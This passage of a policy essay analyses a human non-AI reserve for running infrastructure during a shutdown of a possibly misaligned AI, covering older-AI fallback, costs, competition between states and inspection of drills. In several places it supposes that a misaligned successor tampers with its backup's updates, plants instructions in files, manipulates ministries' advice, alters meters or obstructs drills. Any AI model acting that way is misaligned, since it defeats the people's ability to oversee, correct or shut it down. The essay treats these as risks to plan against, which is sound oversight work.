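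The top-ranked capabilities under most of the pilot's decision rules were mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries. Both are ways of responding to an AI crisis, so planners would have to add the capabilities needed to run ordinary services. The method also identifies what a government needs but doesn't measure what it already has. Its results depend on the scenarios chosen. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 American national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that officials drew from them. A reserve built only for a planned shutdown would be similarly skewed towards that scenario.

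Pendleton and colleagues argue that governments and companies should make AI in infrastructure more resilient now, before changing course becomes too expensive. This applies especially to manual controls and experienced staff, which a utility can keep fairly easily now but would have to recreate from almost nothing after a long handover.

### Falling back on an older AI

A cheaper option is to replace the successor with an older, weaker AI during a shutdown. Some AI safety writers propose requiring AI companies to keep one ready, much as hospitals keep generators. Engineers would choose a model that had worked for years without serious trouble, keep enough computers free to run it, and redirect requests to it when they switched the successor off. The change might take minutes. The older AI could do far more work than 20,000 people, and its skills would not fade from lack of use.

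An AI from before the handover might not understand the work. For example, its training would not cover a power grid that the successor had spent ten years redesigning. Engineers could update it, but if the new information came from the successor, the successor could use each update to tamper with it.

Before the handover, engineers could calculate a digital fingerprint of the older AI's stored file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and print it on paper. A matching code years later would be good evidence that nobody had changed the model, but it would not reveal a flaw that had been there from the start. Developers often train different models on similar data with similar methods, so the older AI might have the same flaw as the successor. A misaligned successor could also leave instructions in ordinary files, and the older AI might follow them when it read the files later.

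The earlier shutdown arithmetic gives a rough comparison of the two backups. Suppose that a shutdown costs 10 with a non-AI reserve but only 5 with an older AI, which keeps more of the economy going. As before, *p* is the probability that the successor is misaligned, and a misaligned system that keeps running causes a loss of 100. Let *q* be the probability that the older AI shares the fault if the successor has one. Falling back on the older AI then has an expected cost of

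5 + 100*pq*.

This is less than 10 only if *pq* is below 0.05. If officials put *p* at 0.25, the older AI is the better choice only if *q* is below 0.2. If they put *p* at 0.5, *q* has to be below 0.1. A weaker AI would probably do less damage than the successor. If it could do at most 50, both limits on *q* would double, to 0.4 and 0.2.

On the first day of a shutdown, officials may have little idea of *q*, because they may not know whether the fault comes from a bad update to the successor or from how they train and test AI in general.

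With both backups, people would not have to decide immediately. They could run the minimum services while engineers examined the older AI, perhaps for weeks. The AI could then start with work where its mistakes are easy to see and undo, such as planning delivery routes. Systems that each do only one job, such as forecasting electricity demand, might be safer still, since they would have fewer ways to cause harm elsewhere. For riskier work, the state could require a delay before a large payment or deletion becomes final, so that a person has time to stop it, as Perez proposes for AI agents generally.

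## What would the reserve cost, and when is it worth the price?

Paying two million people to practise one day a week without AI would cost a country the size of the United States about $40 billion a year, or 0.13% of its output. Training, equipment and old-fashioned services might bring the total to around $100 billion. At that price, a reserve that worked would pay for itself if the chance of a shutdown was more than about 1% a year. Nobody seems to have costed a non-AI reserve before, so these figures rest mostly on assumptions.

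### What the people would cost

The 20,000 specialists imagined earlier could barely staff a large country's hospitals. Suppose instead that the reserve has two million members, a little over 1% of the American workforce, and that each practises one day in five, for a total of 400,000 full-time posts. If each post costs $100,000 a year, the reserve would cost $40 billion a year, or 0.13% of a $30 trillion economy.

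This $40 billion is not much for a growing country. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts growth at an annual rate of 4.3%. At that rate, a $30 trillion economy grows by $40 billion about every 11 days.

The cost rises in proportion to both the number of people and the share of their time they spend practising.

| Members | One day in ten | One day in five | Two days in five |
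|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $0.2 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 500,000 | $5 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| 2 million | $20 billion (0.07%) | $40 billion (0.13%) | $80 billion (0.27%) |
| 5 million | $50 billion (0.17%) | $100 billion (0.33%) | $200 billion (0.67%) |

One day in ten is close to the minimum for American reactor operators. US military reservists generally train for one weekend a month and two weeks a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, which is about one working day in seven. But the simulated people in *The enrichment paradox* needed two days in five to keep even half of their full skill. If real people are like the simulated ones, $80 billion is a better estimate than $40 billion.

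### What the wages leave out

A reserve also needs recruits, equipment and places to practise. The next table adds a rough allowance for each.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | 400,000 full-time posts at $100,000 | $40 billion |
| New recruits | 300,000 trainees at $50,000 | $15 billion |
| Simulators, hand controls, radios and duplicate records | $10,000 for each member | $20 billion |
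| Services run below their best | 5% of essential services produce 20% less than they could | $30 billion |
| Total | | $105 billion (0.35%) |

The last item covers the power stations, waterworks and hospital wards that the state would run without the successor. The estimate assumes that essential services make up a tenth of the economy, or $3 trillion, so 5% of them produce $150 billion a year and a 20% shortfall costs $30 billion. That $30 billion is the least certain figure in the table, because it depends on how much better the successor would have run these services.

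Part of that shortfall would be extra deaths. If wards without AI treated 300,000 patients a year and lost one more patient per thousand than the successor would have, 300 people would die each year to keep the staff in practice. American regulators typically value preventing a death at around $13 million, so this would add only about $4 billion a year to the bill, but the deaths would be much harder to defend to the families. A state could reduce the harm by letting the successor check the doctors' decisions afterwards and raise an alarm about dangerous ones, though the doctors might then come to rely on the alarm.

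### What existing reserves cost

America's military reserves, including the National Guard, are the closest comparison, since they also pay people to stay ready for work they may never have to do. Congress authorised 764,900 members for the 2026 budget year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Their pay came to $28.6 billion, the sum of the figures in the Department of War's *Military Personnel Programs (M-1)* (2026). Operations and maintenance cost another $25.9 billion, according to the department's *Operation and Maintenance Programs (O-1)* (2026), and equipment cost $4.7 billion, according to its *Procurement Programs (P-1R)* (2026).

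The military reserve costs about $59 billion in total, or $77,000 per member. The wages-only estimate for a non-AI reserve is $20,000 per member, and the fuller estimate is $52,500. At the military's cost per member, a non-AI reserve of two million people would cost about $155 billion, or 0.52% of output.

Administration explains more of the difference than weapons do, because equipment is only 8% of the military total. In the Army's reserve and National Guard, about half of the pay budget goes to "administration and support", and less than 30% to trained members' regular drills and annual training. The estimates above leave out the staff who would schedule practice, keep personnel files and run the depots, so they are probably too low.

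This money buys the country trained people at fairly short notice. In testimony on the 2027 budget, Lofgren said the Navy Reserve would have 50,000 sailors ready to fight within 30 days, and called it the nation's "term insurance policy". A waterworks could not wait 30 days for its operators, so a non-AI reserve would have to keep more of its members on duty or close by.

Finland spends much less, mostly on physical assets. It funds its emergency supplies mainly through a charge on electricity, which should raise about €66 million in 2026 and €92 million in 2027, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Funding*. The agency's running costs are another €25 million a year. Its fund holds about €2 billion, mostly in stockpiles. The agency's measures include stocks of peat for energy, a network of resilient shops and the Meri-Pori coal-fired power station (National Emergency Supply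 Agency, 2025).

These figures leave out what Finnish companies spend on their own preparations. According to the National Audit Office of Finland's *Funding base for security of supply* (2025), nobody knows the total, but it is more than the fund could cover. The accounts of a non-AI reserve would have the same gap if the law required hospitals and utilities to pay for their own fallback. The reserve might then look cheap in the national budget while patients and customers paid for most of it.

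The US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, which stores crude oil in salt caverns in Texas and Louisiana, looks cheaper still if you count only its operating budget. That budget was $206 million for 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. At the end of 2025 the reserve held 413.5 million barrels, enough to replace net crude imports for 176 days. Tying up money in that oil costs more than operating the reserve. At $70 a barrel, the oil would have been worth $29 billion, and 4% interest on that is almost $1.2 billion a year, more than five times the operating budget.

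| | US military reserves | Finland's emergency supplies | US oil reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget or income, 2026 | $59 billion | About €91 million | $206 million |
| Share of output | 0.2% | About 0.03% | Less than 0.001% |
| What it buys | About 765,000 trained people | Mainly stockpiles | Storage and upkeep for crude oil |
| What the figure leaves out | Retired members' health care | Companies' own spending | The cost of holding the oil |

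Stocks are therefore much cheaper to keep than people, which is another reason to use bigger water tanks and fuel stores wherever they can replace staff. Stocks are also easier to replace. After a large release during the war in Iran, the U.S. oil reserve fell to 282.2 million barrels in late October 2026, its lowest level since 1982, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Oil stocks in U.S. strategic petroleum reserve fall to lowest level* (2026). Borrowers took much of the released oil and have to return more than they took. The energy secretary estimated in 2025 that filling the reserve completely would cost $20 billion and take several years, according to EnergyNow's *US House Budget Bill Seeks More Than $1.5 Billion* (2025). But oil can at least be bought, while there would be no experienced grid controllers to hire if every country had stopped training them.

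### The reserve as insurance

We can measure both the reserve's price and its benefit as percentages of a year's output. In the earlier example, a shutdown costs 40% without a reserve, equivalent to the whole economy stopping for nearly five months, and 10% with one, equivalent to just over five weeks. If the shutdown would have happened with or without the reserve, the reserve saves 30% of a year's output.

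Let *P* be the yearly cost of the reserve, *h* the chance of a shutdown in any year, and *r* the chance that the reserve works. If a reserve that fails saves nothing, it is worth buying when

*h* > *P*/(30*r*).

For the wages-only estimate, *P* is 0.13. If the reserve always works, the break-even chance is 0.13/30, or about 0.4% a year. The table shows how this changes with the price and reliability. The figures in brackets are the equivalent chance of at least one shutdown in 20 years.

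| Yearly cost (*P*) | Reserve always works | Reserve works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (wages only) | 0.4% (8%) | 0.9% (16%) |
| 0.35 (with training, equipment and services) | 1.2% (21%) | 2.3% (38%) |
| 0.52 (military cost per head) | 1.7% (29%) | 3.5% (51%) |
| 1.3 (ten times the wages) | 4.3% (59%) | 8.7% (84%) |

There is no record of past shutdowns to estimate *h* from. Kokotajlo's 15% chance of total catastrophe under Plan A is not an estimate of *h*, because some catastrophes would leave no time for a shutdown and some shutdowns would be false alarms. Still, someone that worried about AI would probably expect at least an 8% chance of a shutdown within 20 years, and perhaps more than 21%. At those odds, the two lower prices are good value if the reserve works. If the reserve cost ten times the wages, it would be worth buying only for a state that thought a shutdown more likely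 than not.

Reliability matters as much as price, because doubling *r* lowers the break-even chance as much as halving *P*. It is also harder to measure. GAO's *Energy Security* (2026) reports that the oil reserve should be able to release 4.4 million barrels a day for 90 days, but its largest release before 2026 needed only about 1 million a day. The Department of Energy met that lower target only with repeated emergency repairs, and never formally evaluated what it had learned from the release about the reserve's limits.

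The GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, also found that a $1.4 billion project to renew the oil reserve was years late and had dropped one of the four storage sites. At another site, contractors installed new valve controls too high for workers to reach without a ladder. A state planning a non-AI reserve should expect similar mistakes and budget for finding them.

The oil reserve also helps in smaller emergencies, such as hurricanes and pipeline leaks, which makes it more useful as insurance. A non-AI reserve could similarly help hospitals through a cyberattack. But if it saved $30 billion in ordinary outages every ten years, that would cover less than a tenth of its cost, even counting only wages, so the case for a reserve still depends mainly on a shutdown of the successor.

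The calculation leaves out shutdowns that a government would order only because it had a reserve. Suppose a misaligned successor would destroy ten years' output, a loss of 1,000, and officials think there is a one in four chance that theirs is misaligned. The expected loss from leaving it on is 250. If having a reserve persuaded them to shut it down at a cost of 10, the reserve would save 240, compared with 30 in a shutdown that would happen anyway. One such decision in 1,800 years would justify the wages-only cost. Whether a reserve is a bargain or only reasonable value therefore depends a good deal on how governments behave under pressure, which nobody can know in advance.

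### Would practice become more expensive as AI improves?

A person who practices for an hour without AI gives up whatever they would otherwise have done in that hour, which could be a great deal as AI becomes more productive. An engineer who designs ten bridges a day with the successor's help might spend a whole day without it designing the drainage for one. This suggests that a reserve would become harder to justify as the successor became more useful.

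Rising wages would not necessarily make the reserve less affordable. If the economy grew 32-fold and pay rose in step, the wage bill would grow from $40 billion to $1.28 trillion but would still be 0.13% of output. The share might even fall if few people still had jobs, as in Plan A, because most members would be living on a dividend. Their service would take up free time instead of reducing output, and some might be glad of something useful to do.

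People with a comfortable income might want far more than $20,000 a year to spend one day a week at a sewage works. The best candidates might also be among the few who still had jobs. A state could offer status or early retirement as well as money, or require everyone to serve for a time, as countries with conscription do. Conscription would reduce the budget by shifting the burden to the people who had to serve.

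Services that the state runs without the successor are a bigger problem, because their productivity would fall further and further behind everything else. If they produced 20% less than the same resources could with AI at the start, and eventually 97% less, the cost of keeping 5% of essential services this way would rise from 0.1% of output to about 0.5%. The state can avoid most of this by fixing the amount of each service it runs without AI instead of the share. People need the same 50 litres of water a day however rich they are, so the old waterworks would tie up a shrinking share of the economy's resources as it grows.

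Growth can also reduce the share of output that the reserve saves. In the earlier example of an economy that had grown from 1 to 32, a good reserve kept output after a shutdown at 1 instead of 0.3, a difference equal to 2.2% of output before the shutdown. Over a year-long shutdown, the reserve would therefore save 2.2% of a year's output instead of 30%, and the break-even chance of a shutdown would rise to about 6% a year even at the wages-only price.

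That result treats a dollar as equally valuable to rich and poor people. Economists often assume instead that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. Harm can then be measured on a logarithmic scale, where each halving of income does the same harm. On that scale, the added harm from falling to 0.3 instead of 1 is ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2, while the harm from paying 0.13% of income for the reserve is about 0.0013. The break-even chance is 0.0013/1.2, or roughly 0.1% a year.

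The two methods give results that differ more than fiftyfold for the same reserve and shutdown. The logarithmic one is better here because a very rich country would hardly notice the premium, while people who had lost nearly everything would badly need what the reserve could still provide.

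## Would competition wear the reserve away, and could rules protect it?

A non-AI reserve would probably shrink over time unless rules protected it, and much of the pressure would come from inside each country. An office that drops its human staff saves money this year, but the harm appears only if there is a shutdown, which may never happen. Rival states have less reason to cut their reserves than they might think, because a reserve costs very little compared with the growth a successor would bring. But a state might still stop funding its reserve if it suspected that its rival had done so, so a treaty would need inspectors who could tell whether each reserve actually works.

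### Offices and firms that cut staff

Suppose a power company makes a profit of 4% of its revenue, and a good manual fallback would cost 1% of revenue, or a quarter of that profit. A competitor without a fallback could charge less, and customers wouldn't notice the difference until the successor stopped. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of competition to drive out firms that insist on strict human oversight. They add that employers pay payroll taxes and follow minimum-wage and safety rules for people, but face few such costs for AI. Unless a state changed those rules, it would be making the human workers it wanted to keep more expensive to employ.

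The savings are also much easier to see than the damage. Rohde points out that managers can measure the savings from a hiring freeze within the quarter, but nobody can easily trace a shortage of experienced staff five years later to a single decision.

Government offices have no competitors, but an ordinary round of budget cuts, made for reasons unrelated to AI, could still remove a reserve. Rudolf Rojas of the Agriculture Department called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" because of a shortage of staff and contractors, Will reported. The cuts there came first, and AI was meant to fill the gap. But Rojas was one official speaking at a conference, and he would let AI agents work unsupervised only with minimal privileges and strong safeguards. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping people in the loop.

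Britain has gone further and made the saving a principle. In March 2025, Prime Minister Keir Starmer told the civil service that nobody should spend substantive time on a task that AI could do better, faster and to the same standard (Monge, *Government is a messy job*, 2026). Taken literally, this would forbid a reserve, because its members have to practise those tasks.

Monge still expects fewer public jobs to disappear than the headlines suggest. AI could in theory process benefit claims alone, but the law requires an official to answer for each decision. This keeps officials in their jobs but may not preserve their skill, since someone who approves 200 of the successor's decisions a day may never have to decide a claim themselves.

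### Professions that stop taking in juniors

A reserve could also run out of recruits. The 20,000 specialists in the earlier example needed more than 1,000 new trainees a year, and students have little reason to spend three years learning a job that AI will soon do. Kulveit and colleagues call it "anticipatory disinvestment" when people stop learning a skill, and firms stop teaching it, before AI can fully replace it. Employers then have fewer skilled people to choose from and need the AI sooner.

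American office hiring has slowed, which fits this account. In *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US estimate that the country has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. The researchers say the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place" (quoted in Irwin and Brown 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

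AI is only one possible cause, and the researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, when few offices relied on AI, so other causes probably explain at least the start of the decline. Job advertisements are linked more closely to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while it barely changed in the wider economy. But these figures mostly cover office careers, so they don't show whether waterworks are training fewer operators.

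Junior hiring has fallen much further at Anthropic, which uses AI far more than most companies. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, the AI agents employees directed worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Juniors made up 27% of technical hires in early 2025 but 9% in 2026, according to a Chinese summary, 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. Their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%.

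The company also tripled in size within a year. If its technical staff tripled too, the number of juniors would have doubled, from 21 to 42 for every 100 original staff. A fast-growing company can therefore employ a smaller share of juniors and still train more people than before, but a hospital with a fixed number of posts can't.

Employers could also keep the training after automating the work. Greathouse (2026) warns in an opinion article, *AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice*, that leaders weaken their future workforce if they automate junior tasks without replacing what people learned from them. Greathouse cites a 2025 International Labour Organization study, which concluded that AI was more likely to change jobs than to eliminate them. That finding is somewhat reassuring for today's employers, but a full handover would eliminate many jobs.

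People may also leave a profession while it still has jobs for them. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, surveyed graduate students and postdocs at almost 60 institutions. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026) reports that nearly 70% of the 268 respondents had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics, and more than three-quarters said that the speed of AI progress had reduced their motivation. The survey started as a questionnaire for one department at MIT before spreading to others, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. It also measured intentions, and many respondents may still stay.

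The mathematicians replied before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. DeepTech describes that proof as about 17 million lines of code, which a computer had checked but people had not yet understood. A field can keep producing results while fewer people can explain them. A reserve needs people who can explain the results, because the AI that produced them would be off.

### What a reserve costs in a race

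Fear of a rival can make it seem reckless to spend anything on human skills. In *America couldn't govern AI if it wanted to*, Laffin (2026) sees little hope for regulation and describes the realistic path as "beat China and pray that catastrophes are small". Rohde argues that such rivalry makes caution look like weakness. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that rely on people for defence or economic development to fall behind those that give AI more power.

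The direct cost of a reserve, though, would hardly affect a race. Suppose output doubles every year, the limit in Plan A, and the reserve costs 0.35% of it, as in the fuller estimate earlier. A state that pays for a reserve would reach any given level of spare output less than two days after a rival that doesn't. Even if the rival reinvested everything it saved and grew proportionally faster, it would be only about 13 days ahead after ten years.

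People could be a much bigger handicap where speed matters. If a human officer takes ten minutes to confirm an order and the other side's AI takes a second, generals will want to remove the officer. Military rivalry would therefore threaten human command first. Waterworks crews would be at greater risk from their own government's budget cuts.

### A game between two states

Even a small advantage can matter if two states distrust each other. Assume that neither can order a shutdown unless both could get through it, because a state without a reserve would refuse. A reserve is then useful only if both states have one. Suppose, for illustration, that keeping a reserve lowers a state's payoff by 1, and that two working reserves raise each state's payoff by 4. A state that cuts its reserve while the other keeps one can put the people and money to other uses, and gains 2 at the other's expense.

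The table gives the result for one state. The other faces the same choice.

| | The other keeps its reserve | The other cuts its reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 4 − 1 = 3 | −1 − 2 = −3 |
| Cut | 2 | 0 |

Each state does best by matching the other's choice. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, while any one of them can leave to chase a hare. Neither state gains by cutting its reserve while the other keeps one, or by rebuilding alone after both have cut, even though both would be better off if they rebuilt together.

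Let *k* be the probability, as one state judges it, that the other will keep its reserve. On average, keeping is worth 3*k* − 3(1 − *k*), or 6*k* − 3, and cutting is worth 2*k*, so keeping is better only if *k* is above 3/4. Even a government that is 70% sure its rival will keep its reserve should cut. This is discouraging, because few governments are that sure of a rival's secret preparations.

The required trust depends on how much a state gains by cutting alone. If that gain is *g*, keeping is better when

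*k* > (1 + *g*)/4.

With a gain of 1, a state needs to be just over 50% confident, and with a gain of 3, even certainty leaves it indifferent. Above 3, each state does better by cutting, whatever the other does, so both end up with nothing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side makes the sensible choice for itself and the result is one that neither wants.

States that expect to deal with each other for a long time might avoid even that. Suppose *g* is 4, and that if one state is caught cutting, the other cuts too and the arrangement ends for good. Honest states get 3 a year, while a cheat gets 4 a year until the other notices and nothing after that. A government that values each year 10% less than the one before would stay honest unless it expected to cheat unnoticed for about 14 years. One that values each year half as much as the one before would cheat if it expected to go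 unnoticed for three years. The regional drills imagined earlier reached each region once every three years, which might be too infrequent to deter a government that rarely looks beyond the next election.

### Does sharing one successor help?

A shared successor could make cheating less useful. If the successor keeps the peace and both economies are already growing at the agreed limit, a state can't easily turn the money it saves by cheating into faster growth or a stronger army, which reduces *g*. If *g* fell to zero, each state would need to be only a little over 25% confident in the other.

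But one state might rely on the other's reserve. Both would depend on the same system, so engineers in one country could help repair plants in the other. Leaving *g* aside, we can suppose that a neighbour's reserve would give a state some fraction of the 4 it would get if both had one. The state gets 3 after paying for its own, so relying on the neighbour is better only if that fraction is above three-quarters.

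Each country might neglect part of the reserve because it expects the other to maintain it. This seems unlikely for hospitals or waterworks, because both countries would need the crews at the same time. It is more plausible for a factory that makes rare spare parts, or a team that can examine the successor's code, because one country could supply these for both.

The successor could also influence the game, because both finance ministries would probably ask it for advice. A misaligned successor could recommend a harmless-looking saving to each, or give each reason to doubt the other. In the model, it would only have to reduce each ministry's confidence in the other from 80% to 70%. People should therefore set the reserve's budget without the successor's advice, though they would still have to rely on it for much of their information about the economy.

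A reserve would be much safer from competition if it were worth keeping even when the other state had none. If it brought a state more than 3 in that case, keeping it would be the better choice whatever the other did. Its help in cyberattacks and natural disasters would add to that payoff, as would its protection against a partner who cuts off access. After the American order that took two Anthropic models offline worldwide in June, other governments could reasonably conclude that they should be able to manage without a system that someone else can switch off.

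### Quotas, budgets and licences

A treaty could require each state to keep a quota of specialists, such as 20,000, but officials could meet it by listing people who have not practised for years. A better quota would specify a service that inspectors can measure with a meter, such as 60 million litres of water a day from a city's treatment works with the successor disconnected. A government could still prepare two plants for visitors and neglect the rest, so the inspectors would have to choose which plants to test.

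Budgets need protection because a minister can cancel one quickly, while rebuilding a reserve takes years. The treaty could require three years' notice of any cut, roughly the time it takes to train a specialist. The other state could then respond before the cut, instead of finding out later that it had been keeping a reserve alone. A dedicated charge, like Finland's on electricity, would also keep the money out of yearly budget negotiations. But protecting the budget would not ensure that skills are maintained, because an agency could spend the whole sum on consultants and new offices.

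A similar charge could remove the disadvantage to firms that keep a fallback. Suppose the state collected 1% of revenue from every power company and refunded it to those that passed a drill. In the earlier example, the company with a fallback and the competitor without one would then both make a 3% profit, and the competitor would earn the refund if it built a fallback too.

Rohde suggests disclosure rules that make companies report large AI-related job cuts and their spending on training, and suggests that governments favour suppliers that keep apprenticeships. Rohde concedes that suppliers can bend purchasing rules in their own favour and that companies can game the disclosure thresholds. If reporting starts at 100 job cuts, for example, a company can make 99 this year and 99 the next.

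Licences tied to manual practice may be harder to evade because they give each worker a reason to practise. A state could extend the shift rule for American reactor operators to grid controllers and surgeons, counting only the work they did without the successor. Otherwise, people could meet the requirement by watching it work, much as some pilots turned on the autopilot during their tests. The rule would be weakest during shortages, when the regulator would come under great pressure to exempt surgeons who were out of practice so that a hospital could keep a ward open. Advice alone, like the American guidance on hand-flying, would be even weaker than such a rule.

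Voters might defend the jobs for reasons unrelated to a shutdown. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on economic policy, wants to pursue full employment by using revenue from AI-driven productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Such jobs would help a reserve only if people did the work without the successor, but a programme that employs a million people is much harder to abolish than one that few voters have heard of.

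### Inspecting each other's drills

Inspections could create the trust that the game requires if the drills are hard to fake. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival's reserve is real. A real reserve passes 90% of drills, while one that exists only on paper passes 30% if it has enough warning to borrow good staff from elsewhere. After a pass, the government should be 75% confident that the reserve is real, which just reaches the threshold in the original game. If inspectors choose the site on the morning of the drill and a fake reserve passes only 10% of the time, a pass raises that confidence to 90%.

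Surprise drills also carry the risk that a real reserve will fail. It would fail one drill in ten, and a single failure would reduce the other side's confidence from 50% to 10%. In the model, the other state would then cut its own reserve, and both would lose everything even though the tested reserve was real. The treaty should therefore allow time for repairs and new tests before either state responds. Two passes in a row would raise confidence to 90%, as long as the same hidden problem did not affect both tests.

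A drill also shows a rival where a country is weakest. Inspectors could limit this by measuring the water delivered and checking that the successor was disconnected, without recording which valves or people had failed. They would need to bring their own meters, because a misaligned successor might have altered the plant's own meters. They would also need to be people, because using the successor to inspect the reserve for both states, though cheap and convenient, would let the system under suspicion certify its own backup.

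Common depots would make some of this easier. The two states could share expensive equipment, as American nuclear plants do, and each could see exactly what the other had. But a shared depot would be least reliable in a disputed shutdown, when the host country might refuse to open it. A depot in each country, open to the other's inspectors, would avoid this problem but lose much of the saving.

### When a strong reserve looks like a plan to leave

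The better a state's reserve, the more easily it could abandon the settlement, and its rival would know this. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 10% chance that the state plans to leave. A state planning to leave would certainly build a strong reserve, while any other state might build one half the time. On seeing a strong reserve, the rival should raise its estimate to about 18%. That is still fairly low, but it could be enough to start a round of countermeasures that each side takes as proof of the other's bad faith.

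A compulsory reserve would mostly avoid this. If the treaty requires both states to have one, the rival learns nothing from its existence, and the estimate stays at 10%. The rival could become suspicious again if a state went far beyond the requirement, so the treaty might need an upper limit as well as a minimum. The limit should depend on what the reserve contains. Extra ambulance crews wouldn't threaten anyone, but a warehouse of AI chips would, and so would a factory that could make missiles without the successor.

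Drills could cause alarm too, since a country that suddenly disconnects its power stations from the successor may look as if it is preparing to leave or to fight. Letting the rival's inspectors choose the dates would help, because they would have no reason to fear a drill they had ordered. The country would need to give advance notice of any drills it held on other dates.

The successor might also treat a reserve as a threat. A system like Consensus-1 puts its treaty above any later order, so if its designers had not provided for a reserve, it might obstruct the drills even while working as they intended. The two governments would have to write the reserve into the settlement before the handover, because they might not be able to add it later.
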